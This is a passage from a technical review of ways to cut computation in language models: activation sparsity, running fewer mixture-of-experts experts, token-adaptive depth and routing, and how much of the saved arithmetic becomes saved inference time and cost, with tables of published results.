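| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.2 | 39.6 | 50.4 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7 | 40.2 | 58.9 | 68.8 |

The products tolerate the most sparsity, but their sparsity is the hardest to exploit, for the reason given above. The gate and input columns are closer to the sparsity a program can use without a predictor. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tolerates 28% sparsity in its gate values or 39% in all inputs. Even the 53% gate sparsity that Gemma3-27B tolerates saves only about 35% of the block's arithmetic.

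Larger models mostly tolerate more sparsity. This trend is consistent in Gemma but less regular in Qwen, where the products in the 3-billion-parameter model tolerate more sparsity than those in the 32-billion-parameter one. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, raises the sparsity limit in the larger Gemma models and in all the Llama models. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the differences as consistent across architectures, but in their own figures the limit for products is lower after instruction tuning in four of the six Qwen sizes.

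Critical sparsity also varies a lot between tasks. It tends to be higher on tasks where the model scores well, though there are many exceptions. A threshold calibrated on one body of text may therefore set too many activations to zero in another use, which is why the researchers are sceptical of CATS, TEAL and trained predictors.

### Losses at 75% and 85%

*SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) tested three Llama models well beyond these limits. It compared its own method, which retrains the model to work with few active neurons, with methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. The table shows the loss in average accuracy, in percentage points, over eight short multiple-choice tests. R-Sparse is a method related to TEAL that approximates the skipped part with a small extra matrix.

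| Method | 1B at 75% | 3B at 75% | 8B at 75% | 1B at 85% | 3B at 85% | 8B at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | 15.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| TEAL | 12.1 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 23.6 | 24.7 |
| R-Sparse | 11.3 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 22.9 |
| SGA-Sparse (retrained) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Every method without retraining loses more than 10 points at both levels. At the 85% level, the 1B and 3B models score between 37.5% and 40.9% with these methods, only slightly better than the 35% or so that guessing would give. The 1B model seems to lose less than the larger ones only because its starting score of 54.9% was already closer to what guessing would give.

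SGA-Sparse keeps the neurons with the largest gate values, as CATS does, but always keeps the same number of them. The whole model then trains on about 30 billion tokens with the other neurons masked. A neuron masked for one token gets no training signal from that token, but it may be active again for a later one.

Before retraining, gate values are a poor guide to which neurons matter. In the 3B model at 85% sparsity, choosing neurons by their up values scores 9.8 points higher than choosing by gate values. After 10 billion tokens of retraining, choosing by gate values scores 1.5 points higher. Retraining has presumably moved the information about importance into the gate values, so that few neurons resemble neuron 3 in the example. Comparisons of selection rules on frozen models are therefore a bad guide to which rule to train with.

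The small losses reported after retraining probably understate the harm from using fewer neurons. Yin and Li compare their retrained models with the original dense ones, which were not trained on the extra 30 billion tokens of web text. With three quarters of its neurons off, the 1B model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 60.4% to 67.4%, while its score on HellaSwag fell from 63.6% to 59.0%. The extra text probably caused the ARC-Easy gain, since using fewer neurons is unlikely to have done so. The average loss of 0.2 points therefore probably combines a gain from the text with a loss from using fewer neurons. Comparing the models with a dense model retrained on the same text would separate the two effects.

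Results were less favourable on Wikipedia text, where perplexity rose from 9.7 to 12.4 in the 1B model at 75% sparsity and from 6.2 to 7.9 in the 8B model. Loss increased by about 0.25 in both, which is more than most of the gaps between dense and sparse models in the equal-compute experiments, though part of the increase may again be due to the change of text. The retrained 3B model scored 40.5% on MMLU at 75% sparsity and 38.1% at 85%. On GSM8K, it scored 9.2% and 8.2%. The paper gives no dense score for either test, so any drop in knowledge and maths ability from the dense model is unknown.

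The loss after retraining grows with model size, the opposite of the trend in critical sparsity. Yin and Li suggest that 30 billion tokens are too few for the 8B model. Each retrained model also does best near the sparsity it trained at and gets worse with more or fewer active neurons, but the 1B and 3B models trained at 85% sparsity lose only about two points at 95%.

### Sparse steps during pre-training

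A developer could impose the limit from the start of training. Madhyastha and colleagues at Meta trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters this way, mainly to make training faster. They used squared ReLU, which produces exact zeros, and the 2:4 pattern, in which at most two of every four neighbouring numbers may be non-zero. Nvidia's chips can skip the zeros in this pattern.

Applying the 2:4 pattern to activations did not increase training loss. The 1-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.755, against 2.758 for the dense model. This makes sense if about 90% of the activations are already zero. If the non-zero values were scattered at random, only about one in 270 groups of four would contain more than two of them.

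A stricter pattern called Venom can keep only 3% to 12.5% of the values. To fit this pattern, the researchers sorted the neurons into groups and sent each token to the groups that matched it best, so the layer works much like an MoE with very small experts. The loss rose to 2.789 with this method, and to 2.844 when they applied the 2:4 pattern to both weight matrices, which also removes weights that are not near zero.

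The paper's final recipe combines Venom sparsity for activations with 2:4 sparsity for weights, then removes both limits for the rest of training. The smaller model matched the dense baseline after 30,000 sparse steps and then 30,000 dense ones, averaging 52.7% over six tests. When all 60,000 steps were sparse, the average fell to 50.8%. (The paper prints 46.7%, which doesn't match the six scores it lists.) The 7-billion-parameter model needed a much larger share of dense training, with 10,000 sparse steps followed by 38,000 dense ones.

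A model can therefore spend half its training under a severe limit and recover. It recovers during the dense steps at the end, so the matching scores are weak evidence of how the finished model would perform if the limit were reapplied.

### Always-on neurons

Retraining an entire model is expensive. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, leave the model's parameters alone and add a constant to each sparse layer. If $S(x)$ is the input with its small entries set to zero, the layer computes

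$$y = W\,S(x) + W\alpha,$$

where the vector $\alpha$ is the same for every token. The researchers call $\alpha$ a spontaneous neuron, after brain cells that fire without a stimulus. They train only these vectors, so that the sparse model's predictions come as close as possible to the dense model's. Since $W\alpha$ never changes, the program can compute it once and store it.

Adding a constant helps because the skipped values don't average to zero. If a skipped entry is usually around 0.1, adding 0.1 every time corrects most of the error, but not the part that varies from token to token.

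| Llama3-8B | Perplexity with TEAL | With always-on neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.75 | n/a |
| 25% sparsity | 6.88 | 6.92 |
| 50% sparsity | 8.34 | 7.83 |
| 60% sparsity | 11.62 | 9.63 |

At 50% and 60% sparsity, the constant recovers roughly a third of the loss that TEAL adds. At 25%, TEAL adds little loss, and the constant makes this model slightly worse. The researchers trained $\alpha$ on text from the same Wikipedia collection they tested on. When they trained it on ordinary web pages instead, perplexity at 50% sparsity was 7.95, so about three quarters of the benefit remained.

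The improvement on benchmark questions averaged only 1.2% in relative terms, and it was under 1% for models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. That is a good result for so few added parameters, but most of the damage from skipping neurons evidently depends on the token, so a constant cannot repair it.

### Running fewer experts than in training

The simplest way to reduce the compute used by a trained mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is to lower k, the number of experts activated per token. For example, a model trained with eight experts per token can run with only its top four.

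Early results were discouraging. *MoBiLE* (2025) reports that halving the number of active experts lowered the accuracy of a Qwen MoE by 8.5% on GSM8K and 11.6% on HumanEval. The same change lowered the accuracy of OLMoE, a small open model, by 14.4% on GSM8K and 1.8% on HumanEval.

Some of the loss may come from the way the software rescales the router's weights. In the four-expert example from earlier, experts A and B had output weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If k drops from 2 to 1 and the software rescales over the experts that still run, A's weight rises to 1. The model loses B's contribution, and A's contribution reaches later layers at 1.37 times the strength they were trained on. Dividing by the total for the original two experts instead would keep A's weight at 0.73.

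*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) presumably proposes this fix. By default, the size of a "reference set" shrinks with the number of experts that run, but the method sets the two separately. Halving the active experts with the default setting lowered MMLU scores by 2 to 5 points. Choosing a better reference set size, which changes a single integer, removed any detectable loss. The same held on GSM8K, where the default did significantly worse and the model more often reached the length limit before finishing an answer.

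"No detectable loss" doesn't rule out a small loss, and the paper predicts little benefit for models like Mixtral that run two large experts. It also argues that earlier studies of lowering k overstate the loss because they didn't adjust the reference set. The *MoBiLE* figures could be overstated for the same reason, but only if the models there rescale their weights.

A smaller cut seems to be safe more often. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) reports a test on 100 prompts after going from eight experts to six. The answers were good in 90 cases, similar to the original in 10, and bad in none, though the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Also removing 40% of the experts in the later layers produced 23 bad answers.

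### Sparsity inside the experts

Each expert is a feed-forward block, so a program can also skip neurons inside the experts the router chose. Park and colleagues tested this on eight released MoEs with 1 billion to 400 billion parameters. For each token, they set the smallest activations in every active expert to zero, and they recorded the highest sparsity at which the model kept 95% of its average score.

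This cutoff was 26.5% for the smallest model, Granite-1B-A400M, and 90.8% for the largest, Llama-4-Maverick. It was 84.5% for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 87.4% for the 122-billion-parameter one. None of these models was retrained. There are three reasons to be cautious about these results, although they look remarkable compared with the collapse of the dense Llama models at 85%.

First, keeping 95% of a model's full score is much easier than keeping 99%. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70.9% with all its neurons, so the 95% cutoff allows it to lose 3.5 points. Guessing on these tests would score roughly a third, so a 3.5-point loss is nearly a tenth of the model's gain over guessing. In a later run with thresholds, the model scored 68.2% at 57% sparsity and 67.5% at 84%. Most of the loss had already happened by 57% sparsity, so the model's critical sparsity would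 be below 57% with a 99% cutoff.

Second, the high cutoffs depend on the shared expert. Park and colleagues found that neurons in shared experts matter far more than those in routed ones. In the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, eight routed experts and one shared expert run in each layer. If all nine are the same size, turning off 87.4% of all active neurons while leaving the shared expert intact removes 98% of those in the routed experts, so the model runs almost entirely on its shared experts.

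Third, all five benchmarks are multiple-choice. A model that keeps 95% of its score with only 2% of its routed neurons may hardly need the routed experts for such questions. The experiments on reasoning and recall showed that extra experts mainly improve recall of facts, so open questions like those in TriviaQA would be a harder and more informative test. Alternatively, some routed experts may do little for any question. Jin and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5 has collapsed layers, in which masking every routed expert barely matters. If this second explanation is right, the remedy is a better-trained model rather than a better benchmark.

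Skipping these neurons made the 35-billion-parameter model at most 1.2 times faster overall, since the rest of the model still runs in full.

### Do small errors add up over a long answer?

Most of these tests require a single choice or a few words. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

A simple model of the risk appears in *CRISP* (2026), a paper on shortening chains of thought. If every token independently has a probability $p$ of introducing an error that ruins the answer, the chance of getting through $L$ tokens is

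$$(1 - p)^L.$$

If each token independently has a probability $p$ = 0.0001 of making the answer fail, a 300-token answer succeeds 97% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 37% of the time. If skipping neurons doubled $p$, those rates would fall to 94% and 14%. Tests with short answers would therefore show a loss of only 3 points, while the loss on long answers would be 23 points.

The assumption that every token carries an equal, independent risk of error is doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate at a few decision points. If so, slight disturbances to the thousands of tokens between those points would do little harm, and limiting the neurons or experts would matter mainly when it changed the model's choice at a decision point. A model can also correct its earlier mistakes.

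*Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors from switching off neurons compound during long reasoning. The models, including versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, solved maths and science problems with half the neurons in their feed-forward blocks off. The paper reports that methods such as TEAL, which choose neurons afresh for every token, do well when the model works on one problem at a time. Errors at 50% sparsity therefore don't necessarily build up until the model fails.

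The same methods became far less accurate when the model worked on several problems at once, as commercial systems normally do. All the problems in a batch have to skip the same neurons, so the program merges their activations into one set of scores. TEAL's threshold is based on unmerged activations, so applying it to the merged scores no longer skips the intended share of neurons. Across four models, TEAL's average accuracy fell by 58 to 68 points.

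Kim and colleagues replace the threshold with a fixed number of neurons and update the choice every 20 tokens after a few steps with the full network. At a batch size of four, their method beat TEAL by 39.7 points on a 7-billion-parameter model but, judging by the range of TEAL's losses, was still about 19 to 28 points below the dense model. Choosing the neurons only once, before the answer begins, failed at any batch size because the neurons that matter change as the reasoning proceeds.

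Limiting a model's active neurons can also make it write more. Szatkowski and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained to reason at length. As sparsity rose, the reasoning version held up slightly better on GSM8K and improved a little on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It got worse faster on general-knowledge questions because its answers grew longer and hit the researchers' length limit. A higher length limit would remove some of that decline, but the extra tokens would still use compute.

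Sparse attention, which limits the earlier tokens a model can use, has a similar effect. In *SeerAttention-R* (2025), Qwen3-8B with full attention scored 74.5% on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, and wrote about 15,100 tokens per problem.

| Method and limit on earlier tokens | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Quest, 2,000 | 13.3% | 30,000 |
| Quest, 8,000 | 59.6% | 17,200 |
| SeerAttention-R, 2,000 | 56.6% | 19,800 |
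| SeerAttention-R, 4,000 | 72.3% | 16,300 |

*Less Is More* (2025) also reports that attention limits which preserve accuracy at finding a fact in a long text can fail on the same AIME problems, and attributes this to selection errors that accumulate over thousands of steps. This evidence may not apply to neurons, because a model that drops a crucial earlier token loses information it can't get back, while a skipped neuron is available again at the next token. Whether the limit is on attention or neurons, a method that cuts the arithmetic per token by a quarter saves almost nothing if the answers become 31% longer, as they did with SeerAttention-R at its tightest limit.

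## Can the amount of computation vary from token to token?

Computation can vary from token to token if the limit applies to the average over many tokens rather than to each token. In the two comparisons that come closest to a fair test, models with an average limit had a lower loss than models that spread the same total evenly. The usual explanation is that routers assign more computation to harder tokens. They do so in some artificial tasks, but the evidence on ordinary text is mixed.

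Top-k routing runs a fixed number of experts, k, for each token. With k = 8, a layer that processes 1,000 tokens runs its experts 8,000 times. An average limit of eight experts per token allows the same 8,000 runs, but one token may get twelve experts and another four. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* points out that an average limit separates the choice of experts from the amount of computation. Most developers still use a fixed limit, and *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) describes top-k as standard practice in many leading models.

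### Mixture-of-Depths

An influential design with an average limit has no experts at all. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, let tokens skip whole layers of an otherwise dense model:

1. The developer sets a capacity, the number of tokens in a sequence that a layer will process. In the best version, this was 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%.
2. The layer's router multiplies each token's vector by a learned vector to get a single score, $r_i$.
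3. The 256 tokens with the highest scores go through the layer's attention and feed-forward block. The other 1,792 pass to the next layer unchanged.

If $f_i$ is what the layer computes for token $i$, the output is

$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i + r_i f_i & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the top 256} \\ x_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Multiplying by $r_i$ makes the output depend on the score, so training can adjust the router along with everything else.

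A token that skips a layer also skips its attention, so later tokens can't attend to it there. When a layer processes an eighth of the tokens, its attention makes a sixty-fourth of the usual comparisons between tokens. Limiting every other layer worked much better than limiting all of them, and letting the limited layers process fewer than an eighth of the tokens made the model worse. With every other layer limited to an eighth, the average token goes through about 56% of the layers.

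Like expert choice, this selection is awkward when a model writes text, because whether token 100 is among the top 256 depends on the scores of tokens 101 to 2,048, which don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues tested two solutions. One adds a term to the training loss that pushes the scores of selected tokens above a cutoff and the rest below it, so the model can later compare each token's score with the cutoff. This made the main training objective worse by 0.2–0.3%. The other trains a small separate network to predict from a token's vector whether the router would select it, which doesn't affect the main objective. Its predictions became up to 99% accurate, and using them on 500 million held-out tokens did little harm. In use, the number of tokens above the cutoff can vary, so the capacity is only an average.

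The researchers compared models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters on training budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. At equal training compute, Mixture-of-Depths improved on the best dense model's training objective by up to 1.5%. It could instead match the dense model with less computation per token. One version did slightly better than the best dense model and ran training steps about 60% faster, with both models at 220 million parameters. The choice of which tokens skip matters, because the model did far worse than the dense one when the researchers selected tokens at random.

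These results don't show that varying the computation from token to token is better than fixing it. The best Mixture-of-Depths model used as many FLOPs per forward pass as the best dense model but had more parameters. Its advantage could come from the extra parameters, as it does for an ordinary MoE at equal compute.

### Stopping early

With early exit, a token goes through the layers in order and stops when the model is confident enough of its prediction. *River-LLM* (2026) lists several ways to decide when to stop. CALM (2022) uses confidence measures. AdaInfer trains a classifier to predict the layer at which the answer will match the final layer's. SkipDecode instead skips layers according to a preset budget.

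Early exit leaves gaps in the stored vectors, called keys and values, that attention reads in every layer for all earlier tokens. If a token stops at layer 20 of 32, it has no keys or values for the last 12 layers, and later tokens may need them. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Mixture-of-Recursions* that programs can reuse older keys and values or compute the missing ones in parallel with later work, but that both methods add overhead and complexity.

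Early exit also seems to help newer models less. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) scored several generations of models on how much they could gain from stopping early, relative to Llama2-7B, and found that newer generations tended to score lower. It suggests that better training and newer designs, including MoEs, leave fewer redundant layers and shift more of the useful computation to later layers.

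A simple fixed exit can still compete with a more elaborate method if the developer tolerates little loss of accuracy. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) tested LayerSkip on two Llama 3 models. It found the first layer at which LayerSkip came close enough to the full model's accuracy and calculated the speed-up from stopping there. The paper's own method, in which depth is one of two dimensions, was clearly faster on two of the three datasets. On the third, LayerSkip was faster when the permitted accuracy loss was 2%, but not when it was 4%.

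### Repeating layers for some tokens

The looped models described earlier, also called recursive models, can vary the computation by changing the number of passes. Bae and colleagues trained models that select tokens for each further pass, much as Mixture-of-Depths selects them for each layer. In the two-pass version, every token takes the first pass and half take the second, for an average of 1.5 passes per token. The table compares this version with an ordinary model and with one that gives every token two passes. Accuracy is the average over six short tests, and the parameter counts exclude the vocabulary tables.

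| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOPs | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 315 million | 20 billion | 16.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Always two passes | 167 million | 20 billion | 16.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.808 | 42.6% |
| One or two passes | 167 million | 20 billion | 12.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.775 | 42.9% |
| One or two passes | 167 million | 27 billion | 16.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.751 | 43.1% |

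When trained on the same text, the variable model beat both other models while using 25% less compute. In tests with four model sizes and up to three passes, variable models did worse than ordinary ones at the smallest size, 135 million parameters, but matched or often beat them at 360 million and above. A version with up to four passes generated text up to 2.06 times as fast as an ordinary model, with a slight loss of quality.

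Surprisingly, a model improves when half its tokens get less computation, possibly because selection during training uses information from later tokens. A version that assigned each token up to three passes at the start, without using later tokens, had a higher loss than the fixed model that always took three (2.916 against 2.847 at equal compute). However, Bae and colleagues report that their training separates the scores of selected and rejected tokens almost perfectly, which suggests that the model doesn't depend much on information from later tokens. They also had trouble balancing the number of tokens at each depth in the version that assigned passes at the start, so poor balance could explain its higher loss.

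### Thresholds instead of a fixed k

An MoE can vary the number of experts per token through top-p routing, which *THOR-MoE* (2025), a paper on translation, describes. The router sorts its probabilities from highest to lowest and adds experts until their total passes a threshold $p$. If $p$ is 0.8, the example token from earlier, with probabilities of 0.57, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.03, gets three experts. A token for which one expert has a probability of 0.85 gets only that expert, while one with four equal probabilities gets all four. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) caps the number of experts at the model's normal k, so top-p can only reduce computation.

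Top-p routing gives more experts to tokens for which the router spreads probability across several experts. These tokens aren't necessarily hard to predict. The router could put most of the probability on one expert for a difficult token, or spread it across several that would do equally well on an easy one.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, instead give each expert its own threshold. A token runs every expert for which its score exceeds that expert's threshold, $c_i$. After each training batch of $N$ tokens, the program updates

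$$c_i \leftarrow 0.999\,c_i + 0.001\,s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of the token ranked $N/16$ for that expert. With 16 experts, each one then accepts about a sixteenth of all tokens, so a token gets one routed expert on average and may get none or several. A shared expert always runs. The rule also keeps the load roughly even without a penalty, and it doesn't need later tokens. It starts badly, because unsettled thresholds leave experts with too few tokens, so the researchers used expert choice for the first 4,000 steps.

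This experiment is close to a direct test of fixed against average limits, because both models have the same number of parameters and run one routed expert per token on average. At 2.4 billion parameters, of which 0.56 billion are active, the fixed-limit model had a loss of 2.687 and the threshold model had a loss of 2.620. This improvement of 0.067 is slightly larger than the fixed-limit model's improvement over the dense baseline, which had a loss of 2.751. Sun and colleagues calculate that the fixed-limit model would need 1.6 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss as the threshold model.

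The gain may be smaller in the largest current models if they already run eight or sixteen small experts per token. A fixed limit of one routed expert is an unusually weak baseline, because Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that a single full-width expert does worse than the trend for smaller experts predicts.

### Experts that do nothing

Meituan compared letting computation vary by token with a fixed limit of eight experts per token. Each layer of its LongCat-Flash model has 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged. The router picks 12 of the 768 for each token. If four of the 12 are zero-computation experts, only the other eight do any arithmetic.

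Without further control, the model underuses the experts that do nothing. The developers therefore adjust the biases of the ordinary experts after each batch. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives the change as

$$\Delta b_i = \mu \left( \frac{8}{12} \cdot \frac{1}{512} - \frac{T_i}{12\,T} \right),$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received, $T$ the number in the batch, and $\mu$ the size of the adjustment. The first term is the expert's target share of all routing choices and the second is its actual share. If the ordinary experts meet their targets, the zero-computation experts automatically get the remaining third. After about 20 billion training tokens, the average stayed within 1% of eight ordinary experts. The standard deviation grew to about three, so the number still varied a lot between tokens.

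Even so, the total computation per token varies much less. The model activates 18.6 billion parameters for a token that uses no ordinary experts in any layer, and 31.3 billion for one that uses 12 in every layer. Each ordinary expert, counted across all layers, therefore adds about 1.06 billion, and eight of them bring the total to the reported average of 27 billion. A token can use at most 16% more parameters than that average and at most 31% fewer. On average, the design activates about 14% fewer parameters than always running 12 ordinary experts would.

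Meituan compared two versions of a smaller model. One always ran eight experts, with 6 billion active parameters, and the other picked 12, of which an average of eight were ordinary experts. At the same total computation, the variable version had a consistently lower loss during training. This supports Sun and colleagues' result with a stronger baseline, although Meituan was testing its own design.

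### Do harder tokens get more?

Several studies found that routers treat different kinds of tokens differently. *LRCC* (2026) routed tokens in Llama-2-7B through either full layers or approximations that need less compute, and analysed about 131,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) examined a model with 5 to 6 million parameters that reads text one character at a time. The table lists their findings beside those for the larger models. Several of these findings rest on a few example passages.

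| Source | More computation | Less computation |
|---|---|---|
| *LRCC* | Tokens with letters or digits | Tokens without them |
| *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* | Characters in the middle of words | Punctuation, spaces and predictable characters |
| *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, first layer | Other words | Function words, numbers and punctuation |
| Bae and colleagues | Words rich in content | Words of moderate importance |
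| Sun and colleagues, a maths passage | Punctuation, sentence boundaries and numerical results | Common content words |

The studies report conflicting results on how much computation punctuation and numbers receive. LongCat-Flash uses less computation on Chinese and mathematical text than on English, which is hard to explain if the amount depends only on difficulty.

The model's loss on a token is one measure of the token's difficulty. With Sun and colleagues' thresholds, tokens of middling loss used the most experts, and the hardest tokens used fewer. When they trained a smaller model using expert choice within pools of about 2,000 tokens, the number of experts rose steadily with loss. But that model had a loss of 2.910 on new text, compared with 2.844 for thresholds and 2.893 for a fixed limit. Part of the reason is that its routing worked differently in training and in use, so the result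 doesn't show that using more computation on hard tokens is harmful.

Giving more computation to tokens that are harder to predict may not be the best policy. A token can have a high loss because nobody could predict it, such as the name of a new character in a story, and more computation won't help. The best policy is to use computation where it reduces the loss most. Raposo and colleagues add that processing a token also makes it available to later ones, so an easy token may be worth processing because later predictions depend on it. They found that tokens that went through more layers tended to have less certain predictions, but they call this analysis preliminary.

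*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of defining difficulty by using tasks whose difficulty could be controlled. These included arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations and graph problems with 3 to 30 points. One version of the small recursive models set the number of passes in advance, and another determined after each pass whether to stop. Both learned to use more passes on harder problems without difficulty labels. But accuracy dropped sharply on problem sizes missing from the training data, even sizes between those used in training.

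The link between the amount of computation and difficulty disappeared in ordinary language. The researchers adapted a Llama model that repeats its layers eight times and tested it on school maths questions, some made harder by one or two extra clauses.

| Questions | Accuracy, always 8 passes | Accuracy, chosen in advance | Average passes | Accuracy, decided after each pass | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
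| Original | 46.3% | 45.7% | 6.1 | 43.7% | 4.1 |
| One extra clause | 23.5% | 24.1% | 6.0 | 23.0% | 4.1 |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 5.8% | 6.0 | 5.1% | 4.0 |

The models used no more passes per token on harder questions, although accuracy fell by about 40 points. A harder question may just take more steps to write out, without its individual tokens being harder. Compared with taking eight passes for every token, the models saved a quarter to a half of the repeated computation with little loss of accuracy. However, a model trained to take six or four passes every time might have done just as well.

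## How much of the saved arithmetic becomes saved time and money?

The share of saved arithmetic that becomes saved time and money depends mainly on how many tokens the model processes at once. That share is large during training and when a model reads a long prompt. When a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model writes text for a few dozen users at a time, it can be barely faster than a dense model of the same total size, because the chips spend most of their time reading parameters from memory.

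### Reading weights takes longer than using them

A chip has to fetch a weight from memory before it can multiply by it. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates the time a dense model takes to write one new token for each of $B$ requests as the longer of the reading time and the calculating time:

$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{M},\ \frac{2NB}{C}\right)$$

A chip that reads $M$ bytes and performs $C$ FLOPs per second takes $Np/M$ seconds to read a dense model's $N$ parameters at $p$ bytes each, and about $2N/C$ seconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Suppose the chip reads 8 terabytes and performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, and the model has 34 billion parameters at one byte each. Reading the parameters then takes 4.25 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.015 milliseconds. All requests use the same parameters, so the chip could do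 the arithmetic for one token in each of about 280 requests in the same 4.25 milliseconds.

The table applies this to the example MoE from the first section, which activates 4 billion of its 34 billion parameters, and to dense models of both sizes. The times are in milliseconds and are best cases that exclude attention and communication.

| Tokens per step | Dense, 4 billion | MoE, 4 of 34 billion active | Dense, 34 billion |
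|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 4.25 |
| 2,000 | 3.6 | 4.25 | 30.2 |

With one token, the MoE is as fast as the small dense model, because it skips reading the unused experts' weights as well as doing their arithmetic. With 64 tokens, almost every expert is used, so the MoE has to read nearly all its weights and is about as slow as the large dense model. With 2,000 tokens, arithmetic limits the large dense model's speed, and the MoE is seven times as fast as that model.

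For an operator who rents chips by the hour, the cost of each token depends on the time a step takes divided by the number of tokens it produces. For this MoE, that is 500 microseconds of chip time per token in the first row, 65 in the second and 2 in the third. Operators therefore have a strong reason to batch requests, even though an MoE saves the most reading when batches are small.

*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models need about 1,600 tokens per step before arithmetic limits their speed. A long prompt can supply that many because the model processes its tokens together, but while the model is writing a response, each request supplies only one token per step.

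Idle experts take up memory too, because every expert has to stay available. Kimi K3's weights would need 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, although one token uses only 52 gigabytes of them. The weights alone would fill almost eight chips with 180 gigabytes of memory each.

Keeping the experts on a disk instead is very slow. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) describes a computer that ran Qwen3-235B this way. Each token needed about 12 gigabytes of weights, and the model generated 0.44 tokens per second. Reaching a usable speed of 10 tokens per second would require reading 120 gigabytes per second, about 50 times what the disk could deliver.

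### How many experts does a batch need?

Suppose each token picks $k$ of $E$ experts at random, independently of the other tokens. The chance that a token doesn't pick a given expert is $1 - k/E$, and the chance that none of $B$ tokens picks it is $(1 - k/E)^B$. The expected number of distinct experts that the batch needs is therefore

$$E\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{E}\right)^B\right).$$

For a layer that runs 8 of 256 experts per token, this gives:

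| Tokens | Distinct experts | Share of all experts | Expert reads per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 31 | 12% | 7.6 |
| 16 | 102 | 40% | 6.4 |
| 64 | 222 | 87% | 3.5 |
| 256 | 256 | 100% | 1.0 |

At 64 tokens, the layer does 3% of the arithmetic needed to run every expert, but it reads 87% of the weights. That is 28 times as much reading as a dense layer the size of eight experts needs.

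Real routers don't select experts at random. If some experts receive more tokens than others, a batch of independent tokens uses fewer distinct experts than it would under random selection, though the effect is modest. If half of the 256 experts received three quarters of the traffic, 64 tokens would use about 203 experts instead of 222. The formula doesn't apply to shared experts, as Erdil notes, because every batch reads them.

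Neighbouring tokens in the same text share many more experts than they would under random routing. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Lan, 2026) recorded the routing of three open models on Wikipedia articles. On average, a token shared 36% to 49% of its experts with the previous token, compared with 6% to 13% for random routing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, eight consecutive tokens needed about 28 experts per layer, while the formula for random routing predicts 52.

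This overlap helps less on a busy server, where a batch contains one token from each of many unrelated requests. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 tokens used 62% of all experts and batches of 64 used 95%. The second figure looks high. If the tokens are independent, doubling a batch that leaves 38% of experts idle should leave at least 14% idle (0.38 × 0.38). The two figures may come from different settings, but in both cases the chips had to read most of the experts.

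Oncescu and colleagues estimate the time an MoE layer takes as

$$bT + aBk,$$

where $T$ is the number of distinct experts, $b$ the time to fetch one, and $a$ the time an expert needs to process one token. In small batches the first term dominates, so an extra token costs almost nothing if its experts are already loaded. They use this to save time. Each token keeps its few highest-ranked experts and fills its remaining places with experts that the batch has loaded for other tokens.

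With 16 tokens per batch, this cut the time spent in MoE layers by 39% in Qwen3-30B and 15% in Qwen3-235B. When the smaller model used only each token's top three experts, its accuracy on competition maths problems fell from 80.4% to 51.2%. Filling the remaining places with already loaded experts restored it to 80.0%. Oncescu and colleagues report no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but the larger model's score on a programming test fell in every reported setting, from 68.5% to at most 67.1%. *BASE* (2026) more directly caps the number of experts a batch may fetch.

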